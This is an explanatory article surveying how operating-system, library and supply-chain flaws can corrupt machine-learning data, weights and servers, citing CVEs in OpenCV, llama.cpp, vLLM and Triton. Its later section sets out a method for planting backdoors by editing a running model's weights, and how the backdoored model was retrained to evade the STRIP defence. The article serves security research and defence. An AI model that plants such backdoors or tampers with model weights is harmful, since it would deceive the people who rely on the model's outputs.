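# How operating-system and supply-chain vulnerabilities can corrupt machine-learning models and their data

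## What does a machine-learning system rely on the operating system for?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a program adjusts a large set of numbers to fit a set of examples. These numbers, the model's *weights*, determine its outputs. A machine-learning system consists of a model and the programs that train and run it. Those programs are ordinary software that opens files, loads libraries and shares a computer with other programs. A vulnerability is a flaw in such software that lets someone do what the machine's owner did not permit, and an exploit is a way to use that flaw. The vulnerability may be in the operating system, or it may arrive through the *supply chain*, which is the packages, models, datasets and build systems that a project takes from other parties.

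Much research on attacking models concerns the learning algorithm. For example, a researcher alters an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Vulnerabilities in the surrounding software give attackers another route. Someone who can overwrite the file that holds the weights does not need to know how the model learned them. How far an attacker can get depends on what the system relies on the operating system for at each moment, so this section follows one job from start to finish.

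### One training job

Suppose an engineer trains an image classifier on a Linux server with PyTorch, a widely used framework (a library of ready-made parts for building and training models). A graphics processing unit (GPU) does most of the arithmetic.

The engineer first installs packages with a tool such as pip, which downloads PyTorch, the packages PyTorch requires, and the packages those require, and writes them all to disk. Anyone who maintains one of these packages can change what gets installed, which is why *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) treats every maintainer account in a dependency tree as a point of trust. Installing a package can also bring in old bugs from the packages it requires. *PyPitfall* (2025) covers 378,573 Python packages and identifies 4,655 that explicitly require other packages with known vulnerabilities.

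When pip runs, it is a *process*, which is a running program with its own memory. A process cannot reach the disk or the network by itself. It must go through the *kernel*, the privileged core of the operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and processes. Each request to the kernel is a *system call*, such as `openat` to open a file or `write` to put bytes in it. Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)* explains that programs usually make these calls through wrapper functions in the C library, so even opening a file usually depends on code that the program's own developers didn't write.

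Many teams skip the separate installation and start from a *container*, an isolated environment for a program that still shares the host's kernel. A container starts from an image, which bundles the framework with system libraries and GPU software. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that such an image is often built on several others, so no single list declares everything inside it. When NVIDIA patches one of its public base images, the change reaches every training job and deployed model built on it.

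Next the engineer starts the training script. Before training begins, a small program called the dynamic linker finds the *shared libraries* the process needs. These are files of compiled code that many programs load when they run instead of containing the code themselves. Image decoders and mathematical routines are commonly stored this way. Programs usually request a library by name, without a full path, so the linker searches paths recorded in the program file, directories listed in an environment variable, a system-wide index and the standard system directories, in an order specified in the Linux man-pages' *ld.so(8)*. The process loads the file this search finds, regardless of who put it there.

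The linker then maps the library into the process with the system call `mmap`. A *memory-mapped file* is one whose contents the kernel makes available at a range of memory addresses, so that a program can read the file by reading memory. According to Linux man-pages' *mmap(2)*, a program can ask for a shared mapping, where its writes reach the file and every other process that maps it, or a private mapping, where they do not. It can also ask for permission to execute the contents, which a library needs. Once mapped, the library is not isolated from the rest of the process, so an image decoder has the same access to memory as the code that handles the weights.

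A training job also relies on the operating system to read its data. PyTorch can give this work to separate worker processes. The main process picks which examples come next, and the workers open the files, decode them and group them into batches (*torch.utils.data*, 2025). *Benchmarking Storage Systems for Machine Learning Workloads Using NIO Bench* (Morris, Mistreanu and Louie, 2026) recorded the file-related system calls, or requests to the kernel, of six training jobs. One job, an image model with 118,000 pictures to read on each pass, made about 12 million calls. Roughly 6 million were `read` and 4 million were `lseek`, which moves the reading position within a file. Hooks inside the Python script recorded about 13 file operations for the same job. The study was about storage performance, but the gap also matters for security because an owner who logs only what the main script does will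 miss nearly all of the reading.

Most of those calls finished in under a millisecond because the kernel answered them from the *page cache*, its in-memory copy of file contents, shared by every process that reads the file. Normal reads, writes and memory maps go through this cache, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Cache*, though a program can ask to bypass it. So after the first pass over a dataset that fits in memory, the job reads mostly from the kernel's copy and rarely from the disk.

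Each worker still has to run a decoder that turns a compressed image into a grid of pixel values. Whoever creates the file chooses every byte the decoder processes, including those that state the image's size. A decoder that uses the stated size without checking it adequately may contain a memory-safety error, a bug that lets a program read or write memory outside the area it should use.

The batch then goes to the GPU. PyTorch can place it in *pinned* memory, which the kernel will not move or swap out to disk, so that the GPU can fetch it directly. In *A guide on good usage of non_blocking and pin_memory() in PyTorch*, Moens (2024) filled a pinned buffer with ones, started copying it to the GPU, and overwrote the buffer with zeros before the copy had finished. On the second attempt, the data on the GPU was no longer all ones. PyTorch raised no error, and Moens detected the change only by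 comparing the values. With ordinary memory, all 100 attempts gave the correct result. The test demonstrated a programming mistake rather than an attack, but it shows that PyTorch does not check whether the numbers that reach the GPU are the ones the decoder produced.

On the GPU the model computes its outputs for the batch, a loss (a number for how wrong they are), and the direction in which each weight should move to reduce it. In the simplest training rule,

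$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \,\nabla_w L(w; B),$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $B$ for the batch, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for a small step size. The kernel has little to do during this arithmetic. In a trace of one image model, *PyTorch* (2019) describes heavy use of GPU memory-management calls in the first iteration, after which the framework reuses the memory it already has. Training itself took about 19,000 of the 22,000 seconds that Morris and colleagues recorded across their six jobs. The operating system does most of its work around the edges, when data comes in and when results go out.

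A training job saves its results as a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights, often with the state needed to resume training. The process copies this data from the GPU and writes it to a file. In a language-model job that Morris and colleagues traced, the program wrote to a temporary file and then renamed it, a common way to avoid leaving a partial checkpoint after a crash. The Linux kernel documentation's *Concepts overview* explains that written data goes into the page cache first and the kernel writes it to disk later. Any other process with permission to write in the checkpoint's directory can use the same kind of rename to replace the checkpoint with its own file. PyTorch's usual checkpoint format is also based on pickle, Python's built-in storage format, whose files can call functions when a program loads them.

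In the same traces, fewer than a tenth of the files, mainly checkpoints and datasets, accounted for over 90% of the bytes transferred. The rest were mostly Python libraries, configuration files and metadata, which hardly affect storage performance but matter a lot for security because they determine what the process does.

### One inference request

Inference means running a trained model on new input. The server process starts much as the training job did, by loading packages, shared libraries and a checkpoint. It may read the checkpoint into memory or map the file. If it uses a private mapping, later changes to the file may or may not appear in the mapped memory, because the Linux man-pages leave this behavior unspecified. The server then copies the weights to the GPU and waits for input.

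A user's request arrives over the network, and the server collects it with a system call such as `recv`. Library code parses the message. For a language model, a tokeniser then converts the text into integers using a vocabulary file; for an image model, a decoder runs, as in training. The numbers go into a buffer in ordinary memory and from there to the GPU. The PyTorch developer ezyang (2026) notes in *Pinned memory* that vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, allocates these input buffers once at startup, large enough for the maximum number of requests, and reuses them at every step until the process ends. The GPU computes the output, the process copies it back and turns it into text, and another system call sends the reply.

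Answering a request does not change the model's weights, so how long interference lasts depends on what the attacker alters. Altering the buffer spoils one answer, while altering the weights in the server's memory spoils every answer until someone restarts the server. If the attacker changed the checkpoint, a restart does not help. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that the configuration files that route traffic can also send requests to a different version of the model, which changes the answers while leaving the original model intact.

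### What an attacker can corrupt, and why

Corruption can affect a system's data, weights or code. In the training rule above, the batch $B$ is data and $w$ is the weights. The rule itself, including its loss and step size, is code, as are the decoder, the server and the configuration that controls them.

An attacker may want a model to produce wrong outputs in general, or to have a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The attacker may instead want a run to fail, which wastes the owner's time and computing budget, or may want to steal the model, which requires only reading the checkpoint, without corrupting anything. Different targets can serve the same aim. False labels in the data can produce wrong outputs or a backdoor, and so can an edit to the weights, with no training at all. Hostile code inside the process can achieve any of these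 aims, since it can change a batch, rewrite the weights, crash the job or send the checkpoint elsewhere.

These aims differ greatly in difficulty and are easy to confuse. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, looked for bugs in three frameworks and the libraries they depend on. The most common kind made a program crash, hang or run out of memory. Such a bug lets an attacker make a run fail, but planting a working backdoor requires much more control over what the process writes and where.

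Corrupted weights are also harder to recognise than corrupted code. An engineer can compare two versions of a script and read the line that someone added. Cesarano and Monperrus stress that nobody can infer a model's behaviour just by inspecting its weights. They cite 2017 work in which Tianyu Gu and colleagues trained a model that passed standard validation but still produced the outputs an attacker wanted on inputs the attacker chose.

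### Four attacker positions

What an attacker can reach depends on where they start. The table lists starting positions from weakest to strongest. In it, *code execution* means that the attacker can run instructions of their choice on the victim's machine.

| The attacker... | Can reach without any software flaw | Can reach by exploiting one |
|---|---|---|
| supplies a file, such as a training image or a request | What the model learns from that file, or the answer to that request | Memory of the process that parses the file, and sometimes code execution there |
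| supplies a package or a model | With a package: the data, weights and code of the process that loads it, and any file its account may open. With a model: all of that model's weights, plus code execution if the file format allows it | Other accounts' files and processes; the kernel |
| has an ordinary account on the machine | Files whose permissions admit that account, such as a shared dataset folder | Other accounts' files and processes; the kernel |
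| controls the kernel | Every process's memory, the page cache, all files and devices, and the result of every system call | Already has the whole machine |

The middle two rows are closer than their order suggests. A person with an account can make repeated attempts on the machine, but the kernel keeps that person out of the engineer's training process. A package author may never log in, but the engineer loads the author's code directly into the training process. An attacker who only wants to corrupt one model can therefore be better placed as the package author.

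The last row is so broad because the kernel controls access to memory. A process uses virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones using page tables that the kernel maintains. The Linux kernel documentation explains that this translation protects processes from one another. Whoever controls the kernel can therefore read or change any process's memory on ordinary hardware. Containers do not change this, because they all share the host's kernel.

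### Data poisoning needs no exploit

*Data poisoning* means changing training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Ordinary poisoning belongs entirely to the table's first row. For example, someone adds mislabelled pictures to a public collection and an engineer downloads them, but every program still works as intended. Xiao and colleagues also note that poisoning does not depend on a software vulnerability.

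Poisoning training data can also be cheap. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that put the cost of poisoning a web-scale dataset at $60. They also cite Carlini and Andreas Terzis, who installed a backdoor in a model by contaminating 0.01% of its training examples. That model was trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a model to tell matching pairs of examples from mismatched ones.

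An exploit gives an attacker more direct control than data poisoning does. Poisoned examples have to survive any filtering the owner applies, training has to turn them into the intended behaviour, and they can't affect a model that has finished training. An attacker with code execution in the right process can edit the weights directly at any time, and the dataset on disk may show no sign of it. However, this attacker needs a flaw or a foothold, and the owner can remove it by installing a software update, which would not remove false labels from a poisoned dataset.

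A small parsing bug could make ordinary data poisoning harder to notice, even if the bug doesn't let an attacker run code. Xiao and colleagues noticed that a framework's image parser and common desktop image viewers sometimes interpreted the same file differently. A person checking a dataset by eye could therefore approve one picture while the model trained on another. The researchers reported this mismatch as a risk but did not describe a poisoned model that used it.

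### How much code has to be right

All these steps run code that the engineer did not write and mostly will never read. In 2017, Xiao and colleagues measured how much of this code came with three popular frameworks.

| Framework | Lines of code | Dependencies | What they counted as a dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow 1.2.1 | over 887,000 | 97 | Python modules that the code imports |
| Caffe 1.0 | over 127,000 | 137 | shared libraries, as listed by a Linux tool |
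| Torch7 | over 590,000 | 48 | modules in the language Lua |

The dependency figures cannot be used to rank the frameworks, because each comes from a different method. A count of Python modules, for instance, misses the compiled libraries that those modules load. The table does show that Caffe, the framework with the least code of its own, still brought in well over a hundred outside libraries.

Those figures are now out of date. In 2026, Cesarano and Monperrus measured something much larger, a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that covers data collection, training, serving and the underlying infrastructure. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code. Their 11,508 direct and indirect dependency packages add another 309 million, nearly four for every line in the projects themselves. No single training job runs all of this code, so the total is weak evidence of how much any one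 framework has grown since 2017. The dependency graph also leaves out the system calls a container makes and the GPU drivers a job loads when it runs, because it includes only what package managers can resolve.

Xiao and colleagues listed fifteen flaws with numbers in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, and every one was in a dependency. Eleven were in OpenCV, a computer-vision library that decodes image files before they reach the model.

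## How can a malformed input file corrupt what a model learns or predicts?

An image decoder shares the model's memory, so a bug in the decoder can corrupt numbers unrelated to the image. Developers write most decoders, and the fast parts of most frameworks, in C or C++, which leave programmers to prevent memory-safety errors. If a programmer misses one, a carefully made file may let an attacker choose what the program writes to memory and where.

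### How a write lands in the wrong place

Before a program decodes an image, it reserves a block of memory, called a buffer, to hold the pixels. The buffer usually comes from the *heap*, a region of memory that the process divides among its data as it runs. Blocks on the heap often lie side by side.

In a *buffer overflow*, a program writes past the end of a block of memory. Xiao and colleagues found a simple one in OpenCV's code for BMP images. A BMP file can include a palette, which is a list of the colours in the picture. OpenCV reserved room for 256 colours of four bytes each, but copied as many colours as the file specified. If the file specified more than 256, OpenCV wrote the extra bytes over whatever came next in memory.

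An *integer overflow* is an error in arithmetic that often leads to a buffer overflow. Suppose a picture is 40,000 pixels wide and 40,000 high, with three bytes per pixel. It needs 4.8 billion bytes, but an unsigned 32-bit number can only count to 4,294,967,295 before it starts again from zero. A program that calculates the size in 32 bits gets

$$40{,}000 \times 40{,}000 \times 3 \bmod 2^{32} = 505{,}032{,}704.$$

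It reserves about half a gigabyte of memory and then tries to write nearly five gigabytes. Model files can cause the same error. llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware, loads models from a format called GGUF. *CVE-2026-27940 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a GGUF file that made llama.cpp reserve too little memory and write at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end. The developers had fixed a similar bug in the same source file but missed this case.

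In a *use-after-free*, a program frees a block of heap memory but keeps its address and uses it later, when the block may hold something else. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) describes an example in llama.cpp's server, which can be set to unload the model when nobody is using it. A request could arrive while the model was still loaded, then need the model's vocabulary just after the server had freed it. In about one attempt in 100, the researchers got their own data into the freed space, and the server then read from an address they had chosen. They did not turn this into code execution on the server.

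A program can write to the wrong place in memory without crashing. The kernel grants memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and the processor stops a program only if it accesses a page in a way the kernel does not allow. A stray write to another part of the heap does not trigger this check. The program usually crashes later if the write damaged an address it needs, but if the write landed on a block of ordinary numbers, the program keeps running with the changed values.

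A machine-learning process holds many ordinary numbers, including weights, the scores a classifier gives to each possible answer, and the *feature matrix*. This matrix is a table with one row for each sample and one column for each measured property, and many learning algorithms take it as input.

### Searching for wrong answers instead of crashes

In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs that silently change a model's results. They assumed an attacker who can read the program's source code and supply some of its input, but can't block input from others.

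The usual way to find memory-safety errors is *fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and records which ones crash it. The researchers used American Fuzzy Lop, a fuzzer that keeps the altered inputs that reach new parts of the code and alters them further. It detects only crashes, so it would miss an input that makes the program give a wrong answer while running normally.

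Their method, *steered fuzzing*, gets around this by changing the program under test instead of the fuzzer. They start with an input whose correct answer they know, such as a photograph in which OpenCV finds a face. They then add code that catches crashes in the image parser and exits normally, so that the fuzzer ignores them. After the face-detection step, they add a check that deliberately crashes the program if it found no face, so each crash the fuzzer finds now indicates a wrong answer.

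A person still has to decide where to put the check. Stevens and colleagues suggest several places besides the final prediction, including the loss function and the code that stores the model. For example, if the loss keeps coming out as NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation), training may run forever without improving the model. They found seven bugs, but none that caused this problem, which they list only as a possibility.

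| Software | Bug | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | Heap corruption (CVE-2016-1516) | Code execution |
| OpenCV | Heap corruption (CVE-2016-1517) | Crash |
| OpenCV | Wrong rendering of some JPEG images | Missed face |
| libarchive, which unpacks archive files | Heap corruption (CVE-2016-1541) | Code execution |
| Malheur, which groups malware by behaviour | Inadequate bounds check | Altered feature matrix and wrong groups |
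| Malheur | Loss of precision when it scales features | None found |
| scikit-learn, a machine-learning library | Loss of precision with very large numbers | Wrong predictions |

The two precision bugs are the weakest evidence that a malformed file can corrupt a model. In Malheur, the program calculated a value at high precision and then stored it at a lower one. The fuzzer found no rounding difference that moved a sample to another group, so the researchers could not exploit the bug. In scikit-learn, they drastically changed a regression model's coefficients by storing very large training values as a different type of number. But they found that bug by reading the source code, because their fuzzer did not work with Python. Their demonstration also put the values directly into the program's arrays instead of loading them from a file.

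### A face that only some programs can see

The OpenCV rendering bug gave a much clearer result. The fuzzer started from a head-and-shoulders photograph and needed 10.1 million mutations to produce a JPEG in which OpenCV found no face. Google Photos showed an obvious face when it opened the same file, but OpenCV rendered the image incorrectly. Stevens and colleagues ran the search five times and got such a picture each time.

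The model never receives the face, so this alteration doesn't exploit anything the model has learned, unlike the slight alterations that usually fool a classifier. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model, and training a more robust one would not help.

The researchers also tried a simple defence against images that crash OpenCV. They first opened each image with Python's common imaging library and rejected any that it couldn't fully decode. Of 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV, only 7 (0.22%) got through. The paper prints 0.0022%, apparently because someone added a percent sign to the fraction without multiplying by 100. But the filter also accepts the altered face, which is a correctly formatted JPEG. It therefore works well against crashes, which an owner would probably notice anyway, but not against the silent error.

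Disagreement between decoders can also affect training, a risk Xiao and colleagues raised. A file may be cut short or give the same information in two places that don't match, and different decoders handle such files differently. Suppose a reviewer opens a picture labelled "face", sees a face and approves it. If the training code decodes the same file into a grey block, the model learns that a grey block is a face. The reviewer would find nothing wrong by checking the picture and label again.

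Stevens and colleagues used such a mismatch only to fool a detector that was already trained, and it is still unknown how many mismatched files an attacker would need in order to change what a model learns. Owners can avoid the problem fairly easily by having reviewers look at the pixels that the training code's decoder produces instead of opening the original file in a viewer.

### An archive that changed other people's samples

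Malheur reads reports of what suspicious programs did in an isolated test environment. It turns each report into a row of a feature matrix and groups similar rows, which helps analysts recognise families of malware. The reports can come from many sources, in archives that Malheur opens with libarchive. Malware writers therefore have a reason to submit an archive that causes the tool to make errors.

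The important bug was in Malheur's own code. The program used a value that depended on the submitted file to determine where to write, and did not check it properly. Stevens and colleagues added a check that crashed the program whenever this write landed inside the feature matrix, then let the fuzzer search for an archive that triggered the crash. The resulting attack needed only one malicious archive and could overwrite values from other people's samples.

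A malformed file can change other reports in memory, which ordinary data poisoning cannot do because the attacker controls only the samples they contribute. An owner who inspected the submitted reports after seeing strange results would find the other reports intact on disk, since only the copies in memory had changed.

The researchers ran this demonstration with *address space layout randomisation* switched off. With this defence on, the operating system puts the heap and other areas of memory at unpredictable addresses each time a program starts. The researchers say that an attacker facing it would need another bug that reveals an address. They also expect success to vary between operating systems and processor types. They predict that longer fuzzing could produce files that skew the groups more and more, but they do not report how many samples ended up in the wrong group. In 2016 the maintainers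 of libarchive and Malheur blocked this attack by releasing fixes that make the programs reject damaged archives.

### From an image file to control of the machine

Xiao and colleagues came closer to a practical attack, though with a different goal. Of the fifteen flaws they found, they reported only three that went beyond crashes and hangs: two heap overflows and an integer overflow. One of the others was a bug in NumPy, a library for numerical arrays, that let a crafted sound file make a sample TensorFlow program loop forever.

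Their most serious result used the BMP palette bug in OpenCV. They crafted an image that made a sample Caffe classification program open a remote shell, a command prompt that the attacker can use over the network. Through it, the attacker can change any dataset or checkpoint that the program's account can write to. The researchers do not report whether address randomisation was on.

They also found a bug in the BMP code that let a file influence where the decoder wrote pixels. They argue that an attacker could use it to overwrite the classifier's answer, or could use similar bugs to make the program skip part of the model. Both seem possible, but they demonstrated neither. Overwriting the answer may be difficult because, in a simple program, the decoder finishes before the model calculates anything, so the real answer would replace whatever the attacker had written. The weights would be a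 better target, because the program reuses them for every input.

Xiao and colleagues wrote that the earlier work by Stevens and colleagues at Maryland had not found any vulnerabilities that OpenCV's developers confirmed. Stevens and colleagues, however, report that the OpenCV maintainers had acknowledged three by January 2016 and planned to fix them in later releases. The disagreement matters little for the main result about Malheur, whose maintainer fixed the bug.

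Xiao and colleagues found fuzzing poorly suited to errors inside the model. Almost every image of a handwritten digit follows the same path through a classifier's code, so a fuzzer that looks for new paths gets little guidance. Fuzzing probably worked in the Maryland group's face search because the bug was in a decoder, where different files take different paths.

### Memory-safety flaws in current inference software

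Unlike the Malheur attack, an attack on vLLM, the language-model server, had a way to defeat address randomisation. When a user sent an invalid image, the server returned the imaging library's error message, which included a heap address. NVD estimates that this cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about 8. The attacker could then exploit a heap overflow in the JPEG2000 image decoder to run code on the server.

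According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), an attacker could have taken control of a vLLM server process by sending it a link to a malicious video, and a default installation did not ask for a password. The process held the model's weights, other users' requests and the answers to them. The flaw affected only servers running a model that accepts video, and vLLM's developers fixed it in version 0.14.1.

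Another flaw threatened the weights more directly. llama.cpp can save the state of a conversation to a file to avoid processing the same text again. When restoring the file, it multiplied a count from the file by another number without checking for overflow, so it could write past the end of its buffer. NVD's *CVE-2026-43629 Detail* (2026) lists "model weight corruption" and code execution among the possible results.

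As with any change to weights in memory, the effect would last until the server restarted. NVD lists this as a possible outcome but does not describe a working attack. The attacker also needs write access to the folder where the server saves conversations, which rules out someone who can only send ordinary requests.

Network messages can trigger the same kinds of error as files. NVIDIA's Triton is a server that runs models from several frameworks. According to NVIDIA's description of one Triton flaw, published in the vulnerability catalogue GCVE (2025), a request could cause an out-of-bounds write and lead to code execution or "data tampering". *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how the security company Wiz combined this flaw with two others, starting from a small information leak, and found that an attacker could take over the server and manipulate the model's responses. Wiz reported the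 flaws on 15 May 2025 and NVIDIA released a patch on 4 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server*.

Such flaws are still appearing. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describes a flaw, listed on 26 November 2026, in the llama.cpp component that lets other machines run calculations on a server. Anyone who could reach that component over the network could write to parts of the heap without logging in.

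Model files are particularly hard to check because a file can be wrong even when each value in it is valid on its own. In *AI Security at Scale*, Keys gives sizes, scale counts and group indices as examples of values that later determine how much memory a program reserves or where it reads. An index of 500 is fine in a table with 1,000 rows but dangerous in one with 100, so a loader has to check the index against the table's size. Keys traced one such mismatch in a model file to an out-of-bounds read on a GPU, in code that unpacks compressed weights. A read doesn't overwrite anything, but the model could then calculate with numbers that are not its weights.

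A bug that makes only small changes to memory can also let an attacker take over a process. Ollama, a tool for running models locally, had a bug in its handling of GGUF files that flipped individual bits in memory. In *Lethal Language Models*, Gerste used this bug to execute code. All these loaders were supposed to treat the model file purely as data. A pickle file, by contrast, can call functions, so an attacker may not need a bug.

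### How many of these flaws frameworks contain

Researchers have found memory-safety errors throughout the frameworks, not only in the code that reads files. *IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2022) reports that TensorFlow received more than 280 CVE numbers for memory-safety problems in 2021 and 2022 alone. The paper presents a tool, also called IvySyn, that fuzzes the C and C++ functions behind a framework's mathematical operations. These functions declare the types of their arguments, such as a whole number or an array, so the tool can generate suitable inputs without help from an expert. When an input causes a crash, IvySyn writes a short Python program that triggers the same crash through the framework's public functions.

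IvySyn helped the developers of TensorFlow and PyTorch fix 61 vulnerabilities, 39 of which received CVE numbers. These results show that errors are common, but they are weaker evidence of how easily a stranger could exploit them, because IvySyn chooses a function's arguments directly. In a real application, the attacker may control only an image or a sentence, and the code between that input and the vulnerable function may never pass on the harmful values. Christou and colleagues do not claim to automate a complete attack.

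In *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted vulnerabilities more broadly and found 3,049. They searched the code histories of five projects up to January 2023 for terms such as "crash" and "overflow", examined the matches by hand, and added official CVE records.

| Project | Vulnerabilities | Lines of C and C++ |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 2,154 | 2,263,966 |
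| OpenCV | 563 | 1,372,158 |
| PyTorch | 217 | 1,207,216 |
| Caffe | 70 | 61,299 |
| Keras | 45 | 0 |

PyTorch has more than half as much C and C++ code as TensorFlow but only a tenth as many recorded vulnerabilities. The count depends on what developers wrote down, and TensorFlow was the only one of the five projects that published its own security advisories, so the difference doesn't show that PyTorch is ten times safer. The total also includes many kinds of flaw besides memory-safety errors.

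The study covered 3,049 vulnerabilities but drew on only 443 official CVE records. An owner who checks only the CVE catalogue would therefore miss most of the flaws that developers had already fixed, and might see no reason to install the update.

### Who should fix a bug that only changes the answer?

Stevens and colleagues received CVE numbers for three of the seven bugs they found, and each of those three allowed code execution or a crash. The bugs that only changed a model's results received none, and the software's maintainers labelled many of the reports "WONTFIX". Even the Malheur bug that gave an attacker control of the feature matrix got no number, although the maintainer fixed it.

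Stevens and colleagues conclude that people misunderstood the threat. That is probably part of the explanation, since security teams usually ask whether an attacker can run code, crash a program or read secrets. But the cause of a wrong answer is also hard to identify. Models make mistakes even when the software works correctly, and Xiao and colleagues point out that deliberate manipulation is difficult to distinguish from insufficient training. A maintainer who receives one misclassified photograph has little reason to suspect the decoder.

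It is also unclear who is responsible. Stevens and colleagues ask, but don't answer, whether Malheur's maintainers should have to worry about bugs in libarchive, and whether OpenCV should be made slower to handle bad files that other developers failed to filter out.

There is a strong case for fixing memory-safety errors in the library itself. Xiao and colleagues show an OpenCV patch that checks an image's width, height and total number of pixels before decoding begins. The patch adds only a handful of comparisons per image, so it barely affects speed, and it benefits every program that uses OpenCV. The library's developers are also responsible for fixing the rendering bug. Application developers could not reasonably have filtered out the altered face, because it was a valid JPEG that other software displayed correctly.

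Responsibility is harder to assign when a library changes an optional check. vLLM let users send prompts as arrays of numbers instead of text, and it used PyTorch to load them. Some of these arrays can be sparse, meaning they store only some of their values, together with the position of each. MITRE's *CVE-2025-62164* explains that PyTorch 2.8.0 turned off a check on sparse arrays by default. A user could then send an array with false positions and make vLLM write outside its buffer, which could crash the server and might allow code execution. PyTorch's developers changed the default, but vLLM accepted arrays from untrusted users. vLLM's developers fixed the problem in version 0.11.1. Other programs that load sparse arrays from untrusted users need to turn the check on themselves.

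Even flaws that allow code execution can go without a fix or a CVE number for months. Tokarev and Itach began reporting bugs to the llama.cpp project in July 2025. The project closed several of their reports without fixing the bugs, and MITRE, which oversees the CVE system, did not assign numbers despite months of requests. In May 2026 the researchers obtained ten numbers from VulnCheck, a security company that can also issue them. On 1 June, five of the ten flaws were still present, so the researchers published their own patches.

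One of those five was the flaw that could corrupt weights when llama.cpp restored a saved conversation. NVD lists build b9058 as the last affected version, but Tokarev and Itach found the flaw still unpatched in build b9445. Anyone relying on NVD's version range would have wrongly concluded that the newer build was safe.

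## How can a model or dataset be changed in memory while it is in use?

An attacker who already has access to a machine may not need a malformed file. Linux and Windows let administrators read and write the memory of other programs, so an attacker with administrator rights can edit a model while it is answering requests. Ordinary users should not be able to do anything like this, but a Linux kernel flaw discovered in 2026 let them change the cached contents of files they only had permission to read.

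### Editing a running model

Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, planted backdoors by changing a small number of weights inside a running process. Their attacker has administrator rights on the victim's machine and knows the model's structure and weights, perhaps from taking apart another copy of the same product. The attacker can therefore work out the changes in advance and recognise the weights in the victim's memory.

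An attacker who controls the whole machine may still have reason to change a model's weights instead of injecting malicious code. Costales and colleagues argue that investigators can eventually work out what malicious code does, but may never work out what a changed weight is for. A mistake in injected code is also more likely to crash the program than a wrong weight is. Changes to weights in memory disappear when the process ends, leaving the checkpoint on disk clean.

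Replacing a whole model would mean sending tens or hundreds of megabytes to the victim's machine, which network monitoring might flag. The researchers therefore looked for small changes, using a method they call *masked retraining*:

1. Copy some of the training examples, add the trigger to the copies, and relabel them with the answer the attacker wants.
2. Run the model on the original and altered examples together, and calculate each weight's average gradient, which measures how much the loss changes when that weight changes slightly.
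3. In each layer, select the $k$ weights with the largest gradients, ignoring sign. Alternatively, select the block of $k$ adjacent weights with the largest total, so that the attacker overwrites only one stretch of memory per layer.
4. Train again, but change only the selected weights.

The last step turns the ordinary training rule into

$$\Delta w \leftarrow \Delta w - \eta \, M \odot \nabla_w L(w + \Delta w; B),$$

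where $\Delta w$ is the planned change to the weights. The mask $M$ is 1 for each selected weight and 0 for every other, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The clean examples in each batch keep the model accurate on normal inputs while the altered ones teach it the backdoor.

The researchers tried this on four models. The table gives their results for blocks of 100 adjacent weights in every layer. "Triggered" is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model gave the attacker's answer.

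| Model | Weights | Clean accuracy, before and after | Triggered, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of malicious PDF files | 107,400 | 96.54%, 95.73% | 54.07%, 97.26% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,273,504 | 99.24%, 98.24% | 8.93%, 98.60% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 45,879,482 | 95.01%, 92.94% | 9.89%, 96.96% |
| Steering angle of a car | 2,115,422 | 98.05%, 99.98% | 33.16%, 99.93% |

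The steering result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers counted any angle within 30 degrees of the target as correct, and by that measure the model already made the attacker's right turn on a third of the triggered pictures. Clean accuracy rose only because the model they had downloaded still benefited from more training.

Some patches were much smaller. Changing ten adjacent weights (40 bytes) in the PDF detector's first layer made it give the attacker's answer on 93.02% of triggered files and left clean accuracy at 95.50%. The photograph classifier needed changes to 250 weights in each of four layers, about 0.002% of its weights. Changing blocks of weights picked at random worked on 82% of triggered images, compared with 91% for blocks picked by gradient and 93% for scattered weights picked by gradient.

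The attacker also needs little data. With 1% of the training set and changes to up to 1,000 weights per layer, the backdoor worked on more than 93% of triggered inputs for three of the models and on 89% for the PDF detector. The researchers also tested STRIP, a defence that blends each input with other images and flags it if the model's answer stays unusually certain. They retrained the digit classifier so that triggered images no longer stood out, which lowered its accuracy on clean images from 99.12% to 97.36%.

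These experiments concern weights in ordinary memory. If a server has already copied its weights to a GPU, it calculates with that copy, so editing the original would not change its answers.

### Copy Fail

A kernel flaw may give an attacker administrator rights or make them unnecessary. The security company Theori disclosed one such flaw, Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), on 29 April 2026. CERT Coordination Center's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) credits the discovery to Taeyang Lee, working with an AI-based code analysis tool. The flaw let any user write four chosen bytes into the page cache's copy of any file they could read. It affected most Linux distributions released since 2017.

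The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) explains the cause. The kernel lets ordinary programs use its encryption functions. In 2017, developers sped up some of these operations by using the same memory for input and output. When the input came from a file, the kernel passed a reference to the cached file instead of a copy. One algorithm used the output area as scratch space and wrote four bytes past the end of its output, into the cached file. Each design decision was reasonable by itself, and nobody noticed the flaw they created together for nearly a decade.

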